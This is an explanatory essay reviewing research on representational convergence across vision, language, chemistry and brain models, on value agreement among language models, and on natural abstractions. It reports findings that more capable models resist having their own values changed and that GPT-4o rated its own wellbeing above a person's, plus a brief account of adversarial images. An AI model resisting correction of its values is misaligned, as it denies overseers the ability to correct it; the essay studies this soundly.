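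CKA = Σ K̄(i, j) L̄(i, j) / √(Σ K̄(i, j)² · Σ L̄(i, j)²),

where each sum covers all pairs. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling either network's representation doesn't change it.

When each item has only one number, as in the table, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. Here it is 0.47, compared with an average of 0.25 when the items are shuffled. So for the same five items, agreement is above chance when measured by CKA and below chance when measured by nearest neighbours. Both networks put the fruit pair at one end and the bus at the other, which raises CKA, but they swap the banana and the fire engine, so most of the nearest neighbours don't match. Much of the argument about whether networks converge is due to differences like this between measures.

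### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In their view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of one world, so a network that learns enough from either should come to represent that world.

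"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they grow, which narrows the options further. If all this is right, any large enough general-purpose learner would arrive at the same representation.

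Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations tend to occur close together. The best representation for this task makes the dot product of observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If each occurs 10 per cent of the time and they coincide 4 per cent of the time, they coincide four times as often as they would by chance. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so networks trained on either will learn the same similarities.

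This roughly works for colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by which ones occur near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements were much like the one people perceive. But most images fit many different sentences, and some sentences have no obvious image, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech," an example suggested by the paper's reviewers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations are similar but argues that the Platonic interpretation is unmotivated. It objects that the probabilities of events are not themselves a representation, so networks can't be converging on them.

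Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs. Networks that did well on more of 19 test tasks were more similar to one another than weak networks were. The team then compared language models with vision networks on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of models by the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that they shared. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision networks better. The highest score was only 0.16, compared with a chance level of about 0.01 and a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

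They also point out a more mundane explanation for convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. The data also come from people, so a vision network and a language model can form similar representations because both learned what people find worth recording.

### Correcting for size

Large networks can look more alike than small ones for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, the CKA score expected by chance rises with a network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each item. Second, researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

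Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, to find the score τ that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3, for example, becomes 0.14.

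Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks from the original study's model families. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks improve, their representations become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between items. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

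### Neighbours in a larger crowd

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1 per cent, and may be quite varied. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the collection is larger. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, for both networks. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

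| Items available as neighbours | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The scores in the bottom row are still well above chance, but the two networks now choose almost entirely different neighbours. Pairs of networks that process the same kind of input scored much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test doesn't fully explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The neighbourhoods that still matched after Gröger and colleagues' correction are similarly broad.

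To test whether missing detail in captions limits agreement between language and vision networks, Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for each image. Agreement improved at first but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. By CKA, it reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two good vision networks, but it reached only 51 to 58 per cent on a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of images. Language models from different families ordered images within a category in closely matching ways. Language and vision networks therefore differ in their fine structure, though that structure is consistent within each kind of network.

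The trend towards convergence also seems to be weakening. In a test of 55 language models, the newest ones matched a vision network less closely than the earlier trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when the models were measured by how well they predicted ordinary text. These comparisons used a fixed set of vision networks, so stronger vision networks might still allow further convergence.

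### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks organise the world similarly enough, we should be able to match their representations without knowing which items correspond, a little like identifying the cities on an unlabelled map from the distances between them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) did this for networks that represent text. For one pair of networks, it translated representations from one to the other and, in batches of 8,192 texts, the closest match was the right text 99 per cent of the time.

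Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extended the idea to images and text without using any known pairs of image and caption. Their method sorts each network's items into 30 clusters and finds the pairing of clusters that gives the highest CKA. It then repeatedly matches individual items and rotates one space to fit the other.

The method is scored by the share of wrong captions it places closer to an image than the right one. Perfect translation scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 21 combinations of vision and language networks, the method averaged 0.154. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scores 0.0006. When the images and captions came from separate collections, so that the training data contained no true pairs, the method averaged 0.236.

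This translation is crude, but far better than chance and accurate enough to carry over broad categories. The method sorted photographs into ten categories using only the category names, with an average accuracy of 47 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It found essentially every match between text networks. The earlier method averaged 0.41 in the same test on text, with large variation, so its best result overstates its reliability.

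Translation worked best between models that already had high CKA, which accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in success across pairs of models from seven scientific fields. This result is a reason not to dismiss CKA altogether, even though its raw values are misleading when networks differ in size. It also means that some pairs of networks don't share enough structure for translation to work at all.

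### Molecules

Chemistry is a useful check because its data depend less on what people choose to photograph or write about. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models take the positions of atoms as input, while others take text codes, such as CCO for ethanol. The better a model was at predicting the energy of a material, the more similar its representations were to those of the best model.

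The text-based and atom-based models represented small molecules more similarly than vision and language networks represent images. This fits Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument. For a small, stable molecule, the text code contains most of what matters about the structure, so the two descriptions contain nearly the same information.

One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules very well but represented the molecules differently from how other strong models did. Good performance on a single task evidently doesn't require a particular representation. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect MACE-OFF's representation would be less useful elsewhere, and the model performed worse than a more typical one on a broader test.

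The models' behaviour on unfamiliar structures is more troubling for the hypothesis. Most of the models had been trained on materials, and the team tested them on large molecules of a kind absent from their training data. Nearly all of them predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information because they all missed the same chemical features. Models that shared training data were the most alike on familiar materials, even if their designs differed, but on the unfamiliar molecules the most alike were those that shared a design. So similarity between networks' representations is good evidence about the world only if we also know that the networks are right.

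### Brains

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision networks processed the same photographs, and the 36 language models processed captions. Models that performed better tended to be more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision networks.

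These correlations partly come from model size. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they fall to 0.54 and 0.31 after adjusting for the number of parameters. The similarity measure, CKA, has a chance level that depends on a network's width, and adjusting for total parameters may not completely remove that effect. Several of the 36 language models also come from the same families, which share data and design, so the models are not independent tests.

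Other details make a pure size effect less likely. Similarity between vision networks and the brain's visual areas grew towards the later layers, while language models were most similar to areas involved in emotion, memory and abstract thought. Similarity also rose early in training. It helped predict later performance in nine of ten cases, while the reverse was true in only three. Shen and colleagues think brain-like structure may be a necessary step towards better performance, but the fact that similarity predicts later performance doesn't show that it is necessary. Networks may just learn broad categories, which brains also have, before they learn the details that raise test scores.

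The best language models were as similar to the scans as measurement noise allows in 88 per cent of brain regions. The models may still differ from the brain in ways that these noisy recordings, from only four subjects, can't reveal. We also can't infer from a high brain-similarity score whether a network would judge an unusual image as a person would.

### Images that fool only the network

Networks can agree with people about nearly every ordinary photograph and still use different concepts. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an adversarial image, which looks like an apple to us but which a network confidently labels a toaster. Somebody has added a pattern that we barely notice, chosen to push the network's answer as far as possible towards "toaster".

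To see how this is possible, suppose a network calculates a toaster score by multiplying each value in the image by a weight and adding up the results. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and every value changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the score moves by about 0.04. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by about 15. Real networks are more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in them too.

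Adversarial images expose a weakness in all the similarity scores above. The scores average over ordinary inputs, and two different concepts may give the same answers on those inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that patterns of similarity cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, if cows in photographs nearly always stand on grass, two networks could agree perfectly about cows because both respond to grass.

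The gap between networks and people depends partly on how the networks are designed. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained classifiers on several versions of each image at once, from sharp to very coarse, and required consistent answers across them. This makes invisible fine noise less useful to an attacker, because most of it disappears when the image is shrunk.

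The network still made mistakes, but they became easier for people to understand. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. A person would agree that the altered elephant looks more like a dinosaur, so the network's representation of a dinosaur had become more like ours. The network became more like people because of a requirement about how it should treat the photographs, which still came from the internet.

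How much closer is in dispute. Attackers usually work out which pixels to change from the network's gradient, which indicates how each small change would affect the answer. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the design partly hid this information, so the original results overstated how well the network resists attack. Fort responded in 2025 with a note about implementation errors in attacks on such networks. The cloud and the elephant are still good examples of more human-like errors, but they don't show that the network's concepts match ours under every attack.

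### The same answers by different methods

Two networks can also give the same answers but compute them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks that learn modular addition, the way we add hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 makes 2. Some networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. With 12 at the top, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

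Other networks use what the researchers call the pizza method. They take the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle and use its direction from the centre. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, and doubling that also gives 420. This method fails for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network often runs several imperfect copies of the method in parallel, which can make up for such gaps. Networks switched sharply from one method to the other as the researchers varied the network's width and the strength of its attention mechanism, which combines information about the two numbers.

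However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. This procedure is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, different groups of units each narrow down the answer in a different way, and together they identify it. Whether the networks found "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail we include in the description, as with the rule about which side of the road to use.

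### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict the world accurately without finding the law that people use to explain it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained one on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It predicted their paths very well, even in solar systems it had not met before. The researchers then gave it a little further training, this time to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is

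F = G m M / r²,

where m and M are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had already worked out something like this, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the rest.

The network predicted forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned a patchwork of rules that predicted positions but couldn't be carried over to forces.

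The team's general test trains a network on many small, invented tasks that depend only on the true state of the world. A network that has learned to represent that state should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state and usually different answers for two inputs with different states. In the board game Othello, networks tended to treat different positions alike when they allowed the same next moves. Probes like the ones used on AlphaZero could miss this, because a network may contain readable information about the board without relying on it to learn a new task.

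But the orbit network could do its task well without Newton's law or any concept of force. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet followed a regular path around its sun. Johannes Kepler could predict such paths from their shapes alone, decades before Newton explained them. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among networks that have to do many different tasks, and this one had a single task. More data of the same kind didn't help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravity failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens, the small units of data that such networks process, and investigates how a network's built-in biases affect what it learns.

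### The level at which networks agree

The evidence best supports a modest version of convergence. Networks that are good at broad tasks and have learned from similar data represent the main categories of familiar things in similar ways. Networks that process the same kind of input also share much of the finer structure, but vision networks mostly don't share it with language networks. A network trained on photographs can learn the human versions of these categories, but small differences in design affect how closely it matches them and whether the match survives an attack.

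This is less agreement than the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but far more than chance would produce. Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to captions without using any paired examples, which would have been impossible if each network divided up the world in its own way. The shared categories probably come partly from the world itself, since the chemistry models represent matter in similar ways, and not just human descriptions of it. For images and text, nobody has yet separated the world's influence from that of the people who chose what to photograph and what to say about it.

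## Do language models agree on values, and are they independent witnesses?

Language models from rival companies agree closely on broad values, such as putting lives before money, but less closely on exact trade-offs. Because they share so much training text, ten of them may count for little more than one as evidence that any capable learner would arrive at the same values.

### Turning choices into values

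Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit together well enough to count as a set of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and asked it in both orders, because models sometimes stick to one letter whatever it stands for.

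From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

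The larger models' choices fitted this formula better. Their preferences were also rarely circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' choices were circular for less than 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' utilities with one another and found that more capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities. They call this utility convergence and show it in charts instead of summarizing it in one number. Part of the trend may come from cleaner measurement, since weaker models choose less consistently and this noise lowers the measured similarity. If half the variation in each model's scores were noise, two models with identical values would show a correlation of only 0.5.

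Some of the values the models shared are reassuring. For example, more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which is less welcome. Most models had similar political preferences across 150 proposals for US policy, and Mazeika and colleagues link this to earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

The most shocking results concern one model, GPT-4o, so they don't show that other models share its preferences. Its choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. To calculate such exchange rates, the team fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country,

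U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a and b are constants for that country. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then equals N American lives when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, which makes N about 10. The utilities run roughly from −3 to 3, so a fairly modest difference can become a ratio of ten to one.

### How stable the answers are

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, both with and without a "no preference" option. When GPT-4o had to favour one of two countries, it again valued some countries' lives above others. When it could answer "no preference", it did so for every pair of the 11 countries.

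Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked outright. They also found that models often express indifference by always giving the same letter, so averaging over both orders of the options produces an even split. Their method therefore allows for indifference, and the remaining preference probably reflects something about the model. But a preference that disappears when the model can call it a tie may have little effect on what the model does elsewhere.

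Models' survey answers can also change for trivial reasons. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions, sometimes reversing the order of the answers or asking for only the number of an answer. These changes often shifted the average response by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that places a model closer to Japan than to Brazil might therefore get a different result if it listed the answers in reverse order.

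Mazeika and colleagues tested changes of wording, language and answer labels, and the utilities stayed much the same. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a more meaningful change by giving the model a task. The model chose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and the team compared these choices with those it made without a task. They tested five models on 50 outcomes, with 122,500 choices per model.

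The broad order barely changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

The rankings were most stable for world events, which included extreme outcomes such as nuclear war, and less stable for human lives. We would expect this if many of the unstable comparisons are near-ties. The human-life outcomes differ mainly in which of seven regions the person lives in, so a model that values all lives about equally could rank them differently from one task to the next. Other shifts are harder to explain as near-ties. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video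 script and for none in the other tasks.

### Models from different companies and countries

Models from the United States and China agree closely about everyday dilemmas. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses that reflected ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. Five American and five Chinese models chose among four responses at a time. The researchers compared how often each model chose each of the ten values, and every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00.

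Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the same questions, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this contrast with the models is due to sample size. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered 15,000 in five different wordings, so chance affects the human profiles much more. Two of the ten models also wrote the responses that all ten chose from. Still, the average model profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average human one. A model therefore resembles an average of many people more than any one person, as we might expect from a system trained on the writing of millions.

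Although the models agreed about dilemmas, their descriptions of their own values only weakly matched their choices. In a standard questionnaire they put self-direction, universalism and benevolence first, and these answers had a correlation of 0.32 with their choices in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people.

A second comparison found that models largely agreed on how to rank values, but their preferences were mild. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models from nine American and Chinese providers choose between acts related to care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Sanctity came last in all ten models, and authority came first in eight. If each model had picked its lowest category at random, the chance of all ten picking the same one would be about one in two million. The agreement is therefore unlikely to be chance, but a shared source would explain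 it just as well as a shared discovery would. Authority averaged 1019 points and sanctity 972 on an Elo scale like the one used for chess players, where a gap of that size usually means winning about 57 per cent of the time.

Asking a model in another language doesn't necessarily produce another culture's view. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages. Its hypothesis was that the languages would differ more on 15 dilemmas that depended on a country's institutions than on nine that did not, but it found no such difference.

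### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers when they have no list to choose from. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning by comparing a neural network's representations of them. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. Some models also used the same words. When asked to advertise phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

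Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the agreement. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. But answers to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 70 to 72 per cent.

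Some excess similarity remained. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 80 per cent for similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new test of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of metaphors for time included a river. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a popular human choice. To find out, we would need to know how often people choose it now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

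### Where the agreement could come from

The most obvious common cause is the text that models learn from first. Companies all use large parts of the public internet, including the same religious texts, novels, laws and arguments about who was in the wrong. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap drives utility convergence. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this idea by finding that models already separate kinds of moral language internally after this first stage of training. Later training changes some of that structure.

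Models can also learn from each other. Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote, and model-written text ends up on the internet. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the overlap between models from different countries. An American and a Chinese model may therefore share a source even if their developers have never exchanged data.

Companies then train their models to give answers that human raters prefer. If the raters get similar instructions and reward the same polite, cautious style, they will push different models in similar directions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that turning a basic text predictor into an assistant makes its expressed values less varied and also shifts them. The shift differs between models, however, so this training doesn't simply make them all express the same values.

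Some companies also write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and, according to *Claude's new constitution*, uses it in training. Models trained on the same document will tend to agree with it and with each other. Because the constitution is public, it may also end up in the training text of other companies' models.

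We can detect shared sources most easily when models are wrong, much as a teacher suspects copying when two students make the same odd mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Questions about values have no agreed answer key, so we can't check for shared mistakes this way. But models that share so many mistakes about facts probably share some about values too.

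### Counting the witnesses

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The effective number of independent judges is

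n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is only 2.18. However many such models we add, it can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Suppose we want to know whether a moral judgement is a forced solution. We start with a 10 per cent chance that it is, or odds of 1 to 9. Each model has a 90 per cent chance of endorsing the judgement if it is forced and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. One model's endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

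Suppose ten models endorse the judgement. If they are independent, we multiply by 1.8 ten times. If they all copied one source, we multiply by it once. Kohli's correlation gives a case in between, where ten models are worth about 2.2 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation comes from a different kind of task.

| Relationship between the ten models | Effective number | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the judgement is forced |
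|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 357 | 97.5% |
| Correlated like Kohli's judges | 2.2 | 3.7 | 29% |
| One shared source | 1 | 1.8 | 17% |

The same ten answers can leave us almost certain or still very doubtful, depending on where the models got them.

Even counting the models as one witness may overstate the evidence they provide. If human writing overwhelmingly supports a judgement, a model trained on that writing will probably endorse it whether or not the judgement is forced. Suppose the chance of endorsement is 95 per cent either way. The odds that the judgement is forced are then multiplied by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the chance that it is forced stays at 10 per cent. The models' endorsement is evidence only that people endorse the judgement, which we already knew.

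Agreement among language models is good evidence about whether training on human text reliably produces the same broad priorities, but it doesn't tell us whether a learner without that text would end up with them. Ten companies making separate attempts is a fair test of the first question, even though their models share human text as a source, because the effect of that text is part of what we are testing.

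### Models with different sources

A better test would compare models that learned from different cultures or periods. A modern model told to pretend that it lives in 1930 has still learned from later text, so several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text.

These models tend to repeat the attitudes of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model that was trained on pre-modern Chinese works and reproduces their views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued it as a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The phrase made such text more likely, and after a neutral opening the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice. Still, nothing in the training led the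 smaller model to reject the prejudice. We can't conclude that a more capable learner would repeat it, because these two models have only 107 million and 349 million parameters and are far weaker than current assistants.

Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or the modern GPT-5.5 and predict whether it would call various situations good, bad or neither. People often believe that past generations were more moral than we are, and this belief weakened more among those who talked to Talkie. The experiment measured what people thought of the past, so it is only indirect evidence of how the two models' values differ. Talkie is also much smaller than GPT-5.5, and the researchers point out that no available pair of models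 differs only in when the training text ends.

A fairer comparison would be to train models of the same size and design on separate collections of text, give them the same later training, and ask them to make the same forced choices. If a model trained on text from Qing dynasty China and one trained on text from Edwardian Britain both ranked outcomes as today's models do, each would add real evidence. Their training text would have to be free of modern material, which is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that modern material leaked in through document metadata. About 98 per cent of that model's text also comes from a single university library's collections, so it represents only a small part of the world in 1913.

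All these models would still learn from people, and agreement between them might reflect human nature or centuries of contact between cultures. To test whether a learner could find values without being told, researchers would have to remove moral content from the training text. The period models' training text still contains it, and removing it thoroughly would be hard. Words like "cruel" and "generous" describe and judge at the same time, and a story can show that betrayal is wrong just by describing how the victim reacts.

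## Is "good" a concept that learners converge on?

A learner that studies people will probably form a concept of what people call good, but there is little evidence that a learner without human sources would form the same concept. Researchers don't have a capable model trained on text without moral content, so they have to rely on theory and on experiments with models already trained on a great deal of text about what people think is right and wrong.

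### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but you can predict what it will do to a thermometer from its temperature alone. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that most everyday concepts resemble temperature in this respect. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth makes three claims:

- for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system;
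- these summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use, such as "tree" or "car";
- a wide variety of learners, human or not, come to use roughly the same summaries.

A summary that fits this description is a natural abstraction. In a gas, for example, molecules collide so chaotically that even a tiny uncertainty about their positions soon makes the positions useless for prediction. Only quantities that the collisions can't change, such as the total energy, remain useful, so anyone who wants to predict the gas will need them. Each of the three claims could still fail on its own. The world might have short summaries that people don't use, or machines might get by with different ones.

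Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner can be sure that another has its concept. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas, and let Λ be a summary such as the temperature. The summary has to satisfy

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), and H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ. The first condition means that once you know the temperature, studying the molecules in one part tells you nothing more about the other. The second means that you can work out the temperature from either part alone.

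Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the gas. If Alice's summary satisfies both conditions, she can always calculate it from any summary Bob uses that satisfies the first. To see why, suppose someone flips a bent coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's exact bias accounts for everything the batches have in common, and you can nearly always tell from either batch which side comes up more often. Anyone who knows the exact bias therefore also knows which side the coin favours, even if they have never thought about it in those terms. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only concepts that satisfy both conditions come with this guarantee, and that the result survives small errors.

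The theorem shows that Bob has the information, but he may never use it. Some systems also have no summary that passes. "Good" is unlikely to pass if we treat human societies as the separate parts, because we would need to be able to infer it from any one society alone. Someone who had studied only the Machiguenga would have a different idea of a proper offer in the ultimatum game from someone who had studied only the whalers of Lamalera. A vaguer concept, such as approval of returning favours, is more likely to pass.

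Wentworth claims that the things people value, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether human values themselves are. Niceness and cooperation seem more likely to Wentworth to be natural abstractions, though even they may be specific to an environment made up mainly of human minds.

Aliens who had never met us would probably know about circles but not about cricket. If they watched a few matches, they would need a concept of cricket to predict what the players would do next. "What humans call good" could easily be like cricket, a concept that any capable observer of people would pick up. It is much harder to say whether good is more like a circle, a concept that learners would reach without observing people at all.

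### Agreement that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a less ambitious alternative, that learners form the same concepts, called convergent abstractions, when they meet similar data under similar pressures. The match may also depend on some shared feature that nobody has thought about. For example, sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, because they all had to move quickly through water. But they also all had a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same seas without one, look nothing like them. The post's main example of a match that fails under pressure is the apple that a network took for a toaster.

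A mismatch matters most when a system searches hard for whatever scores best by its own concept. Suppose an AI's idea of a good plan matches ours except for one plan in 10,000, and it rates these bad plans above all the others. If it chooses the best of ten plans, it will choose a bad one about once in 1,000 tries. If it chooses the best of 100,000, it will almost always choose a bad one. The post therefore warns against relying heavily on the moral concepts of models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, even if the model is genuinely good in ordinary use.

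Some commenters doubted that the two hypotheses differ. One argued that nearly every learner faces the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to save time and memory, and that if agreement needs more than those, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. Another pointed out that concepts group similar things together, and similarity depends on how you measure it. Colours that are close together in one standard colour system can be far apart in another. A natural abstraction would therefore need a natural measure of similarity, whereas a convergent one needs only learners that happen to measure similarity in the same way. A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids the need to choose a measure, but the critic answered that nobody has established this.

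One commenter suggested that human moral instincts are adaptations for intelligent primates that live in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so all human cultures might share a concept of good that intelligent ants would lack. Another objected that instincts and concepts are separate, since people are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic but understand both ideas. The objection is fair, because an ant that studied us could learn what we mean by "good" without being motivated by it.

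*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes nearly all convergence to similarities between the learners. Its example is two hypothetical programs that change pixels on a 6 × 6 grid. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the middle black and the rim white. If both programs have to be short, the first will distinguish top from bottom and the second will distinguish middle from rim, although both work on the same grid.

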